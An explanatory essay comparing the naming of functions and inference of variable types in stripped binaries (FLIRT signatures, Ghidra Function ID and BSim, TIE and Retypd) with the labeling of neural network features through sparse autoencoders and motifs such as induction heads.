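# Naming functions and variables in stripped binaries compared with labeling neural network features

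## What stripping removes from a program and what a trained network never had

A stripped binary is a compiled program that no longer contains the names its programmers gave to its functions and variables. Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code, put names back as they read in order to understand malware, find security holes and fix old software whose source is unavailable. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain trained neural networks through their internal parts, do work that looks similar. They pick out one part of a network, collect the inputs that make it respond, and attach a short description, or label.

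Whether the two jobs are alike depends first on what each analyst starts with. A binary is what remains of source code that people wrote, while a network comes from a training run and never had such a source.

### How names get into a program and out again

Programmers name functions and variables in languages such as C, and a compiler turns the text into instructions for a processor. *Introduction to the DWARF Debugging Format* (Eager, 2012) describes this as recasting the source into simpler and simpler forms, discarding information at each step. The result consists of basic operations on registers (the processor's few storage slots) and numbered memory addresses. Oracle explains in a blog post on symbol tables that a function at this level has an address and a size but no name.

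Names stay in the file only so that other tools can use them. A symbol table lists functions and global variables, each with its name, address, size and kind, so that a linker can join separately compiled pieces into one program. Debug information, which a compiler adds on request, also records the names and types of arguments and local variables, where their values are stored, and which source lines correspond to which addresses. In DWARF, the format Eager describes, these records form a tree. For a program that only prints a greeting, the top entry is for the source file, and below it are entries for the function `main` and the type `int`.

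A program can run without any of this. The usual tool for removing it on Linux "discards all symbols from object files", according to GNU's *strip(1)* manual page. A milder setting removes only the debug information, so analysts also find files that still have function names but no local variable names. The manual also describes how developers can ship the stripped program and keep the debug information in a separate file. Even the harshest setting leaves the dynamic symbol table in place, because a program that uses shared libraries needs it at run time, as a post on the Sourceware mailing list points out. Companies strip commercial software to save space and protect their intellectual property, according to *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* (2023), and many malicious programs are also stripped to resist analysis.

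### One small function, before and after

Here is a short C function of an ordinary kind:

```c
size_t count_byte(const unsigned char *buf, size_t len,
                  unsigned char target)
{
    size_t count = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++) {
        if (buf[i] == target)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

The function reads `len` bytes of memory starting at `buf`, compares each one with `target`, and adds one to `count` at every match. Given the six letters of "banana" and the letter "a", it returns 3.

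A decompiler tries to run compilation backwards. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, set out the stages of a traditional one. It decodes the bytes into instructions, translates those into an intermediate language, works out which blocks of code can follow which, traces how values move, infers types, and finally rebuilds loops and conditions as C-like text. After compilation and stripping, `count_byte` might come back from Hex-Rays, a widely used commercial decompiler, looking like this:

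```c
__int64 __fastcall sub_401136(__int64 a1, unsigned __int64 a2, char a3)
{
  __int64 v3;
  unsigned __int64 i;

  v3 = 0;
  for ( i = 0; i < a2; ++i )
  {
    if ( *(_BYTE *)(a1 + i) == a3 )
      ++v3;
  }
  return v3;
}
```

The name `sub_401136` means only "the subroutine at hexadecimal address 401136". Hex-Rays' *Igor's tip of the week #34* explains that IDA, the company's disassembler, generates such names when it prints a listing, because the syntax requires a name and the file contains none. The placeholders `a1` to `a3` stand for the arguments and `v3` for a local variable.

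Stripping left all the operations in place. The loop still visits each byte, compares it and adds one on a match, and the function still returns the total. Sizes also survived, so `a2` still takes eight bytes and `a3` takes one. `count_byte` makes no calls itself, but every place in the program that used it still calls address 401136, and an analyst can list those places.

The names are gone, and so are most of the types. `buf` is now a plain 64-bit number, `a1`, and only the expression that reads a byte at `a1 + i` shows that it is an address. The `const` qualifier, which marked the buffer as not to be modified, is also gone. The listing doesn't show whether `target` was a signed or an unsigned byte, because an equality test compiles the same way for both. Programmer-defined types lose even more information. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (Chen, Lacomis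 and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a structure called `pnt`, whose two members, `x` and `y`, hold the coordinates of a point. The decompiled version has two arrays of two numbers each, `v1` and `v2`, and no hint that either one is a point.

Even a better decompiler could not recover some of this lost information. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows a `for` loop and a `while` loop, with differently named counters, that compile to identical instructions, so an analyst cannot tell from the instructions which loop the programmer wrote. The `i` in the listing above was not recovered from the binary either. Decompilers use a simple rule of thumb to name loop counters `i` and `j`, as Chen and colleagues mention, so the output would have used `i` even if the source had said `pos`.

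A pair of listings in *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows how much the missing names matter. With symbols, the decompiled code contains names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`, and a programmer can guess the subject before reading any operations. Hex-Rays claims that renaming `v3` to `counter` can by itself bring "immediate clarity". The company sells the tool used for the renaming, but the listing of `sub_401136` does need exactly that change.

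A function without a meaningful name can still contain strong clues to its purpose. Hex-Rays' *Introduction to Decompilation vs. Disassembly* includes a function labeled only `sub_4061C0`, which copies "smtp." into a buffer, scans a second string for byte 64 (the code for the @ sign), and appends whatever comes after it. Anyone who knows how email works will suspect that it turns an email address into the likely name of a mail server. The local variables in that sample have readable names only because someone at Hex-Rays typed them in.

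### Neurons, superposition and dictionary features

A neural network has no functions or variables in this sense. It consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list on. The weights make up most of the network's parameters. The numbers in the lists are its activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations for each one, so every neuron has a value at every token. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides what any particular neuron should respond to.

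Some neurons are easy to describe anyway. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic gives examples from InceptionV1, an image network. One neuron responds to cars, and the weights leading into it detect windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah mentions another neuron by its catalogue number, 4C447, which he recognizes only because he has worked with the model for years. He says the pictures he shows next to such neurons are more like variable names than decisive evidence of what the neurons do.

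Many neurons are hard to label this way because they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network encodes, though Olah admits he has no definition he finds compelling. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

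Olah describes toy networks that pack five features into two dimensions. If the five directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction picks up a false signal of cos 72°, about 0.31, which a modest threshold removes. The two directions farther away give negative readings, which do no harm if the network sets negatives to zero. But when two features on either side of a third are active together, the third reads 0.62 although it is absent. The packing is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active at the same time. Researchers can show that this happens in toy networks, while Olah calls the evidence for large models suggestive.

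To get at the directions, researchers borrowed a technique called dictionary learning from applied mathematics, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts. The result was the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns from the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes a much longer vector $c$ with $N$ entries, most of them zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of this step:

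$$c = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the autoencoder learns $W_{enc}$ and the two $b$ vectors in training. It then rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_N d_N$$

Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda(c_1 + \dots + c_N)$, which discourages switching on many entries at once. The directions $d_j$ are the dictionary features, and $c_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is active. Researchers choose $N$ and $\lambda$, so the number of features to label depends partly on those choices. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes dictionary features as substantially easier to interpret than single neurons. It uses GemmaScope 2, a current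 set of such dictionaries for Google's Gemma models.

This invented example shows the kind of evidence an analyst has. Feature 20817 in a dictionary is inactive on nearly all text, and these four passages from a large collection activate it most strongly. Each number is the activation at the italicized word.

| Passage | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| The permit *expires* on 31 March unless the holder renews it. | 9.2 |
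| The yoghurt at the back was a week past its *sell-by* date. | 8.7 |
| We cannot consider applications that arrive after the *deadline*. | 8.1 |
| Your session has *timed* out. Please log in again. | 7.4 |

Many people would label the feature "deadlines and expiry dates", but "time limits" or "things that stop being valid" would also fit, and the four passages are not enough to determine which is best. The number 20817 is a position in a dictionary, much as 401136 is a position in a program.

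### Olah's table and the row it lacks

An essay of June 2022 by Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets the two fields side by side in a table. In slightly plainer words, it pairs them like this:

| For an ordinary program | For a neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| The compiled binary | The parameters |
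| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The architecture |
| The contents of memory during a run | The activations of a layer |
| A variable, or a place in memory | A neuron, or the direction of a feature |

Nobody can understand `count_byte` by trying it on every input, since a 1,000-byte buffer has 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. Reading the code works because the code is a short description of what the function does on all of them. But a reader has to know what the variables hold. Olah's essay gives the example `y = x + 5`, which is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. A reverse engineer must therefore divide memory into variables and, in the essay's words, "assign meaning to positions in memory".

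Olah then applies this to networks. Each parameter describes how earlier activations affect later ones, much as an instruction describes what happens to memory, so understanding a parameter requires understanding the activations it connects. He concludes that finding and understanding interpretable neurons is arguably the central task of interpretability, just as understanding variables is central to understanding a program.

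Olah's argument is good, but it comes from one side of the comparison. He presents the essay as an informal note on intuitions and concedes in the talk that he does not know much about reverse engineering ordinary software. According to Hex-Rays, people who do it for a living almost never analyse a whole binary and look for the suspicious parts instead, which is less thorough than the argument might suggest. The point about variables still holds for the parts they read. The comparison between memory and activations is less exact, because programmers and hardware both favour layouts in which a byte holds one thing, whereas activation functions only sometimes align features with neurons.

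The table has no row for source code because networks have no equivalent. Software developers write source code and then compile it. Olah says in the talk that people set a training objective for a network and turn it directly into parameters, and that "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

The programmer gave the function now listed as `sub_401136` a name. The developer may still have that name in a debug file, and researchers who compile open-source programs themselves can use debug information as an answer key. An analyst who calls the function `count_matches` has missed the original name but described the function correctly. A function's new name can therefore be judged by whether it matches the original and by whether it accurately describes the code. Feature 20817 never had an original name, so its label can be judged only by how accurately and specifically it describes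 what the feature does.

An analyst may justify a name for `sub_401136` on four grounds. The function's bytes may match those of a function in a known library. Its use of data may show what a value means. For example, a value that starts at zero, grows by one at each match and is then returned to the caller is a count. The code may also resemble loops elsewhere in which programmers tended to call that value `count`. Finally, the analyst may test a guess by running the function on "banana" and "a" and checking whether it returns 3.

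Each ground has a counterpart for feature 20817, at least in principle. Someone may already have studied a matching feature in another network. The feature's effect on the model's output may show what it is for. A language model may propose a label from the top passages, drawing on the many texts it was trained on. An experimenter can also write new sentences about deadlines, or force the feature on, and watch what the model does. It is not yet clear whether a label backed in these ways can meet the standards that analysts apply to a name.

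## Naming a function by matching it to a known library

The most cautious way to name `sub_401136` is to wait until its code matches an already identified function. Analysts who follow this rule strictly leave unmatched functions with their placeholder names because they think a wrong name does more harm than a missing one. The designers of FLIRT, the IDA disassembler's library recognition feature, took much the same position. FLIRT first appeared in 1996, according to Hex-Rays' *Unveiling IDA Pro 9.0*, and IDA still uses it.

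FLIRT names functions that the program's developers did not write. Programmers use library functions for routine jobs such as comparing strings or opening files, and a linker often copies those functions into the finished program. After stripping, the copies look like the rest of the program's code. Hex-Rays' *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* counts 58 library functions in one compiler's version of "Hello, world!" and only one function written by the programmer. The company estimates that about half of the functions in real programs come from libraries. An analyst who works these out by hand learns nothing about what makes the program different from others.

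Hex-Rays considers a false match worse than a missed one, and says that ideally there should be no false matches. Analysts rely on library names to decide which functions to skip. If a match is missed, they spend some time reading a function they could have skipped. But if a function that uploads stolen passwords gets the name of a date-formatting routine, they may never open it, and they will also misread the functions that call it.

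### How FLIRT tells similar functions apart

FLIRT uses signature files prepared in advance from a compiler's libraries. Each function's signature contains its name, a pattern made from its first 32 bytes, and extra information to distinguish similar functions. IDA checks at every byte of a new binary whether one of these functions could start there.

FLIRT masks the bytes that change from program to program and compares only the others, because comparing every byte would fail. A call instruction, for example, contains the address of the function it calls, which isn't yet known when the compiler builds the library. The compiler writes zeros, and the linker or the system loader fills in the real address later.

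Many functions also start alike. Hex-Rays takes its examples from old 16-bit libraries, where the bytes `55 8B EC` are a standard opening that prepares the stack. FLIRT stores such shared openings once, in a tree. Here is a shortened version of one, with two dots for each variable byte:

```
55 8B EC
├── 0E FF 76 04 .. .. .. .. .. 59 …    _registerbgidriver
└── 1E
    ├── 07 8A 66 04 …                  _biosdisk
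    └── B4
        ├── 1A C5 56 04 …              _setdta
        └── 2F CD 21 06 …              _findfirst
```

IDA follows the branch that matches the next bytes and ignores the rest of the tree. The number of comparisons therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of functions, which matters because one signature file for Microsoft's MFC library contains 33,634 names.

Two functions can share the same first 32 bytes, as do `_chmod`, which changes a file's permissions, and `_access`, which checks them. FLIRT then uses a CRC16, a 16-bit checksum, computed from the 33rd byte up to the next variable byte. This covers 20 bytes for `_chmod` and 18 for `_access`. The checksums differ, so the functions can have separate names.

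In the Hex-Rays example, `_tolower` and `_toupper`, which convert a letter to lower and upper case, have the same checksum. A variable byte comes so early that the checksum covers only three bytes, which are identical in both functions. The signature therefore also records the position and value of a later byte, which is 00 in `_tolower` and FF in `_toupper`, and FLIRT distinguishes the two functions by that byte alone.

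`_strupr` and `_strlwr` convert a whole string to uppercase and lowercase, respectively. Their fixed bytes are identical, and they differ only in the function they call for each letter, `_toupper` and `_tolower` respectively. IDA can therefore name either one only after it has named the function being called. If it hasn't done that yet, it postpones the decision to a second pass.

The method cannot tell `_remove` from `_unlink`. Both ask the operating system to delete a file, and they have the same fixed bytes and make the same calls. Hex-Rays calls this a collision and finds it surprisingly common, especially in C++ libraries. Whoever makes the signature file chooses by hand which functions to keep, by editing a text file. The function itself has no trace of which name the programmer used, so even the artificial intelligence that Hex-Rays said would be needed to automate this choice could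 at best guess from the surrounding code. Either name is fine for an analyst who wants to know what the function does.

### Short functions and names by reference

Collisions do more damage when the functions are very short. Hex-Rays gives the example of a function that only returns zero. One programmer might write it to report that an operation succeeded, and another to report that a device is missing. If a library contained such a function, IDA would put the library's name for it on unrelated functions throughout a program.

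FLIRT therefore leaves out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to an external name, and the person who makes the signature file can discard others. This can cause IDA to miss other functions too. For example, if it fails to recognize `tolower`, it may also fail to recognize `strlwr`, which calls it. Some important functions are also tiny. In one Borland library for OS/2, 20 functions, including `read` and `write`, contain little more than a call to another function, so the only way to distinguish them is by which function they call. FLIRT requires that evidence before it names them, even though it misses some matches as a result.

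In Hex-Rays's own test on a "Hello, world!" program, FLIRT recognized every function except one that consisted of a single jump, and it made no false matches. This is a good result, but the program was very easy, and Hex-Rays didn't claim that false matches would never occur.

A newer version of FLIRT can name some functions that the original had to leave out. Hex-Rays' *Overview* describes version 11 of the signature format, which comes with IDA 9.5 and records the references that a library function makes. The original method used a called function to identify its caller. With the new format, IDA can also use a recognized library function to name the code and data it refers to, including helper functions that never had signatures of their own. For example, if a function is `strlwr`, then the function it calls for each letter is `tolower`, however ordinary its bytes look. But if the first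 match is wrong, IDA will give the helpers wrong names too.

### When the compiler changes

FLIRT has a separate signature file for each compiler, because different compilers can turn the same source code into quite different bytes. It examines the start of a program to identify its compiler, then uses the matching file.

Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering tool from the US National Security Agency, has a similar feature called Function ID. It computes a hash, a short number that stands in for a longer piece of data, from the body of each unknown function and looks for the same hash in a database. Ghidra's help page *Function ID Plug-in* recommends building each library in the database with a single compiler and fixed settings. According to the page, most false matches involve functions with only a few instructions, and Ghidra ignores candidates below an adjustable threshold. Others involve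 longer code patterns that recur in unrelated functions. For example, clean-up routines for two unrelated structures may both check that a field isn't zero and then release the memory it points to.

For such cases, a user can require more evidence before Ghidra applies a name. One setting requires a second hash to match, which helps when a distinctive constant sets the function apart. Another requires at least one calling or called function to match as well. According to the help page, every such measure reduces false names but causes more missed ones. Ghidra lets the user adjust this balance, whereas Hex-Rays decided in advance which kind of error to avoid.

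Markarian (2023), in *Function Identification Threats in Embedded Systems*, tested how much the exact build matters. He compiled the compression library zlib in 30 ways, varying the version, the compiler and its settings, made Function ID databases from the results, and searched for matches across the builds' test binaries. Two-thirds of the builds had more matches with their own binaries than with any others, and for the remaining third, their own binaries tied for the most matches with at least one other build's. These match counts show that coverage usually depends on the build, but not how many of the names were right.

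Ghidra's other matching tool, BSim, can match functions despite some differences between builds. Quarkslab, a security company, worked out BSim's method from its source code. BSim starts from the decompiler's intermediate code and removes compiler noise, such as unused processor flags and routine stack handling. It then hashes each remaining value's size together with the operation that produced it. Over three rounds it mixes in the hashes of the inputs, so each final number represents a small tree of operations. In `count_byte`, one tree would be roughly "add `i` to `a1`, read the byte at that address, compare it with `a3`". Other numbers describe how the branches connect.

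Each function thus becomes a collection of numbers, and BSim gives more weight to the rare ones, because nearly every program adds two integers somewhere. If $w_A(f)$ is the weight of pattern $f$ in function $A$, the similarity of two functions is

$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{f\in A\cap B}\min\big(w_A(f),\,w_B(f)\big)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{f\in A}w_A(f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{f\in B}w_B(f)^2}}$$

The score runs from 0, for no shared patterns, to 1, for complete overlap. If two functions have 20 patterns each, all of weight 1, and share 19 of them, the score is 19/20, or 0.95. The pattern that doesn't match may be a quirk of one compiler, or it may be the single operation that makes the two functions do different things. The score is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to check which it is.

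Quarkslab calls the score reliable but lists several weaknesses. Very small functions produce few patterns. When a compiler merges one function into another, the result may resemble neither. The weights come from an undocumented collection of programs, and patterns that are rare in Windows software may be common in small-device firmware.

### A match carries over old mistakes

All these tools copy existing names, and none of them can check whether a name is right. This hardly matters for a standard library, since the names come from the people who wrote it. But analysts also build signatures from their own work. Hex-Rays shows how to export a signature for a function that an analyst has named in one binary and apply it to a later version. If the analyst misunderstood the function, an exact match will still copy the wrong name to the later version, where it will look more official because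 IDA displays the function as library code.

The same problem arises with Lumina, the Hex-Rays service through which users share names for functions they have analysed. Hex-Rays (2026) describes Lumina as matching whole disassembled functions, whereas FLIRT matches bytes. The reliability of a Lumina name depends on the judgement of the user who supplied it. Ghidra's help page recommends switching Function ID off before building a new database, so that names from other databases don't get mixed in with the verified ones. Matches can also be forged. In *Issues with FLIRT aware malware*, McMaster (2011) forged one, and IDA listed the altered function as library code.

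### What could serve as a library for networks

Neural network features can be matched exactly only between copies of the same model. Everyone who downloads an open model has the same parameters, so if they also use the same dictionary, feature 20817 is the same feature for all of them and they can share a label for it. This is less useful than FLIRT because it covers only models that someone has already studied. A library function appears in thousands of new programs, but a newly trained model doesn't contain recognizable pieces of an old one.

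Two models trained separately will have different parameters even if they learn to do the same things. Part of the difference is just the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but not the outputs. Training also starts from random values, and dictionaries can differ from one training run to the next. A compiler with fixed settings, by contrast, normally turns the same library source into the same bytes each time, apart from the variable bytes that FLIRT masks, and signature files depend on that consistency.

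Researchers can instead look for recurring motifs, small mechanisms that many networks seem to learn on their own. The best-known one in language models is the induction head. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head uses that information to continue repetitions. In "Ms Okafor rang this morning, so I called Ms", it finds the token that followed the earlier "Ms" and makes that token, "Okafor", more likely to come next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the one before it.

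Researchers find induction heads in a new model by feeding it a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head attends mostly to the token that followed the current one the first time. Common word patterns can't explain this, because the sequence is random. An analyst who sees this behavior can reuse the name "induction head" and much of what is already known about the mechanism, as an IDA user does after matching a function to `strcmp`.

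FLIRT compares a function's code, whereas this test compares behaviour on one sort of input, and the same head may do other jobs on normal text. The name "induction head" is also more general, closer to "sorting routine" than to the name of one function in one version of a library. Researchers understand few motifs this well, so most parts of a network would get no name this way.

Copying labels from one model's features to another's would cover far more. Suppose somebody has labeled feature 20817 "deadlines and expiry dates", and a second model has a feature that seems to respond to the same text. The two features' directions can't be compared directly, because the coordinates of separately trained models are unrelated. For example, the seventh number in one model's activations has no special relation to the seventh in the other's. Researchers must either fit a translation between the two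 sets of coordinates or run both models on the same text and compare when the features are active.

Suppose they do this on a million tokens. Each feature is active on 1,000 of them, and both are active together on 900, far more than the one expected by chance. If each feature is counted as either on or off, their correlation is 0.90. But the new feature is also active on 100 tokens where the old one is not. If those tokens all come from passages about prison sentences, the old label is wrong for a tenth of the tokens that activate the new feature.

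Even complete agreement on a million tokens would leave room for doubt, because comparing activations is, in the terms of Olah's table, comparing values in memory without comparing the code that uses them. When `count_byte` runs on "banana" with the letter "a", it stores a 3 in memory. A program that halves the length of the word also gets 3, and so does one that counts the different letters in it. Testing more inputs would expose the difference only if they included words for which the programs give different results.

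`_tolower` and `_toupper` show why such near-matches are risky. They agree on everything that FLIRT checks first but do opposite things. FLIRT can separate them because whoever builds the signature file has both functions in full and can search for the byte that differs. An analyst who doubts a FLIRT match can settle the question by comparing the whole function, and the functions it calls, with the library's copies. Identical instructions with identical data do the same thing on every input, including untested ones.

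No such final comparison is available for features of two separately trained models. Similar directions aren't enough to establish a match, even when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other and the coordinates still correspond, because a direction's effect depends on the weights in later layers that respond to it, and fine-tuning may have changed those weights. A convincing match would have to hold on sentences written to separate deadlines from similar concepts, such as prison terms and opening hours. The two features would also need to have similar effects on their models' outputs. Finally, the analyst would have to rule out other features in the second model that fit nearly as well. Otherwise the label would be ambiguous, as with `_remove` and `_unlink`, but without the assurance that both candidates do the same thing.

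All that work would justify using the same label for both features, but it wouldn't make the label correct.

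## Inferring types from how a program uses its data

An analyst who finds no library match for `sub_401136` can still learn a lot from its instructions. The loop reads memory at `a1 + i`, so that sum must be an address, whatever the programmer named the variables. On a strict view, a description should contain only what such uses imply. In *TIE*, Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley (2011) set out to infer as much as the binary code supports, "but never more by simply guessing".

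This kind of reasoning mostly produces types rather than names. A type records how large a value is and what a program can sensibly do with it, such as reading through an address or multiplying a number. Decompilers need types to turn raw address arithmetic into array elements and structure fields. Types also rule out bad names, such as `count` for an address. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual nickname for inferring types this way, duck typing, which means that if a program uses a value like a pointer, it is a pointer.

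### Constraints for one small function

According to *BinSub* (Smith, 2024), most tools that infer types without running the program work in two phases. They first go through the code and write down a constraint for each operation, then look for types that satisfy all the constraints.

`count_byte` is short enough that we can infer its types by hand. Let $\tau_x$ be the unknown type of $x$, let $\text{ptr}(\beta)$ be the type of a pointer to data of type $\beta$, and let $A \sqsubseteq B$ mean that a value of type $A$ can be used wherever a $B$ is required.

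| Operation in `sub_401136` | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| Read one byte at `a1 + i` | The sum has type $\text{ptr}(\beta)$, and $\beta$ is 8 bits wide |
| Add `a1` and `i` to get that address | One of them is an address and the other is a number |
| Set `i` to 0, then add 1 on each pass | $\tau_i$ is a number |
| Repeat while `i < a2`, compared as unsigned | $\tau_i$ and $\tau_{a2}$ are the same unsigned 64-bit type |
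| Test whether the byte equals the lowest byte of `a3` | $\beta$ fits that byte of `a3` |
| Set `v3` to 0, add 1 on a match, return it | $\tau_{v3}$ is a 64-bit number, and $\tau_{v3} \sqsubseteq \tau_{result}$ |

Since `i` is a number, `a1` must be the address, and its type is $\text{ptr}(\beta)$, a pointer to bytes. This is more than the decompiler listing showed. The comparison implies that `a2` is an unsigned 64-bit number, because processors have different jump instructions for signed and unsigned comparisons and the loop uses the unsigned one.

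The constraints don't determine whether $\beta$ and `a3` are signed, and neither did the listing. They also don't determine whether `v3` is signed, because adding one is the same operation for signed and unsigned numbers. The declared size of `a3` is uncertain too. C's `memchr` declares the byte it searches for as a four-byte `int` and then uses only the lowest byte, and `count_byte` would compile to the same loop if its programmer had done that.

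The choice between pointer and integer also depends on a convention. The table treats `i` as a number because it starts at zero, but in C zero can also be the null pointer. Without that row, the rest of the table also fits a reading in which `i` is an address that starts at zero, `a2` is the address where it stops, and `a1` is an offset. The instructions alone don't rule this out, but a tool can reasonably exclude it because no sensible programmer would write it.

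The constraints don't identify each variable's role. An analyst can add that `a2` limits how many bytes the loop reads and that `v3` counts matches, but the programmer could have called them `len` and `count`, or `n` and `hits`. The byte in `a3` could be a `target`, a `delimiter` or a `newline`.

### Library calls as starting points

Callers can settle some of the open questions. Suppose another function passes a string `s` and the result of `strlen(s)` to `sub_401136`. In the C standard library, `strlen` takes the address of characters and returns an unsigned size. So `a1` receives an address and `a2` receives a size, which rules out the strange alternative.

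Lee and colleagues give a similar example, a function that stores `strlen(buf)` in the memory that `out` points to and later sets `c` to that stored value minus one. From the declaration of `strlen`, their tool TIE infers that `buf` points to characters and that the stored value is an unsigned 32-bit integer. It follows that `out` is a pointer to an unsigned 32-bit integer and that `c` is probably an unsigned integer too. The Hex-Rays decompiler of the time showed both `out` and `c` as plain `int`.

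Functions imported from shared libraries keep their names after stripping, and library matching can recover more names. Smith reports that Ghidra and IDA both pass types from a called function to its callers by default. This works well in programs that call many familiar functions. It doesn't help with types that the program's developers defined, which analysts have to rebuild by hand.

An error spreads along the same path. Suppose a false library match gives the name `malloc` to the function that supplies the length. `malloc` returns the address of newly reserved memory, so `a2` now appears to be an address. The loop compares `i` with `a2`, so `i` is labeled an address too. Only one of `a1` and `i` can be an address, so `a1` becomes a number, and that type may then spread to every caller that passes a string. A tool that requires `i` to be a number will at least reach a contradiction. Noonan,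 Loginov and Cok (2016), in *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code*, believed that IDA stopped propagating types when it found a conflict, though IDA's exact algorithm was secret.

### From equal types to subtypes

The simplest way to solve the constraints is unification, which treats every copy as an equation. If the program copies `y` into `x`, then $\tau_x = \tau_y$. Unification is fast, but compilers often use one value for two purposes. For the call `f(NULL, 0)`, where `f` takes a pointer and an integer, a compiler may set one register to zero and pass it twice. Unification then gives both parameters the same type, which has to be as vague as "any 32-bit value" to cover both.

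Misreading an instruction in one function can cause type errors in its callers as well. Compilers sometimes emit `push ecx` just to reserve space for a local variable, regardless of what the register `ecx` contains. If a tool mistakes this for the function reading a parameter from `ecx`, unification gives the same type to all the values that `ecx` happened to hold when the function was called. Noonan and colleagues ran into this so often in early experiments that their workarounds became a large part of the analysis.

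With subtyping, copying `y` into `x` requires only that the type of `y` be a subtype of the type of `x`, written $\tau_y \sqsubseteq \tau_x$, rather than equal to it. In the `f(NULL, 0)` example, the type of the zero must then be acceptable for each parameter, but the parameters' types need not match. According to Noonan and colleagues, TIE was the first system to apply subtyping to machine code. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each variable's type. For `c` in the `strlen` example, the lower bound is an unsigned 32-bit integer and the upper bound is any 32-bit value. The gap between the bounds shows how much about the type remains undetermined. Lee and colleagues tested TIE on 87 programs from coreutils, a collection of small Unix command-line tools, and found its types up to 45% more precise than those of existing tools, meaning closer to the types in the source.

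Noonan and colleagues' own system, Retypd, also handles polymorphic functions, which work on data of any type. Every program that reserves memory through `malloc` gets back addresses for quite different purposes. If `malloc` had a single return type, a customer record and an image buffer would each acquire the other's fields. Retypd gives it this type instead:

$$\text{malloc} : \forall \tau.\ \text{size\_t} \to \tau*$$

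For any type $\tau$, `malloc` takes a size and returns a pointer to $\tau$, and each call can have its own $\tau$. The inferred type of `memcpy`, which copies data from one place to another, also requires that the data at the source be acceptable at the destination. C's declaration leaves out this requirement, so the inferred type gives an analyst more information.

Retypd also records separately whether a function reads or writes through a pointer. If a function reads through a parameter but never writes through it, Retypd marks the parameter `const`. It could therefore restore the `const` that `count_byte` lost in compilation, since the loop only reads from `a1`. In tests it recovered 98% of the `const` marks on parameters in the original source. It missed most of the rest because imprecise types for one or two common library functions had spread to their callers. It also added `const`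 to many parameters where programmers had not written it, and Noonan and colleagues had no simple way to check how many of these additions were correct.

The full test used 160 optimized 32-bit programs for Linux and Windows. Separately built copies that kept their debug information supplied the correct types. The main measure was distance, roughly the number of levels between the inferred type and the source type in a hierarchy of types, from 0 for an exact match to a maximum of 4. Retypd averaged 0.54, compared with 1.70 for SecondWrite, which uses unification. TIE scored 1.58, but its developers had tested it only on coreutils, where Retypd scored 0.51. Differences between the test programs are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

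Retypd's method is hard to implement and can be slow on large functions. Smith's BinSub reformulates the method in a simpler theory. Over 1,568 functions, it ran 63 times faster than Retypd on average, with similar precision.

### Weighing hints and learning from examples

Constraints cannot settle every question about types. For example, two neighbouring positions on the stack may be fields of one structure or two separate variables, and both can compile to the same instructions. A tool can then combine clues as evidence. Suppose the program copies both values together, which is four times as common for fields of a structure, and another function uses only one of them, which is twice as common for separate variables. If the odds start even and the clues are independent, the combined odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of a structure.

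OSPREY, published in 2021, belongs to this family. Abusabha and Hwang say it handles uncertain type evidence probabilistically, whereas the tools above derive types from fixed rules. A wrong clue makes the right type less likely without necessarily ruling it out, but an analyst can't treat the resulting probability as a deduction.

Learned systems infer types using patterns learned from programs whose types are known. Zheng and colleagues explain that TYGR turns a function into a graph in which each point is a value and each link is an operation, and a neural network passes information between neighbouring points. In `count_byte`, the byte read at `a1 + i` would raise the estimated chance that `a1` is a pointer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *TYGR* that the system beat earlier ones by at least 26.1% in overall accuracy and at least 10.2% on structures.

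Learned systems are most useful for what Zheng and colleagues call orphan variables, which the program uses so little that there are almost no constraints to solve. A constraint solver gives these a very general type, while a trained model can predict a more specific one from the surrounding code. It could also predict that `a3` is unsigned, if loops like this one in its training programs usually had unsigned bytes. Such predictions are often wrong. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) reports an average precision of 75.84% for its learned system ByteTR, so about a quarter of the types it predicts are incorrect. Analysts have the least reason to trust these models on malware, because its developers can deliberately make their code unlike anything in the training data.

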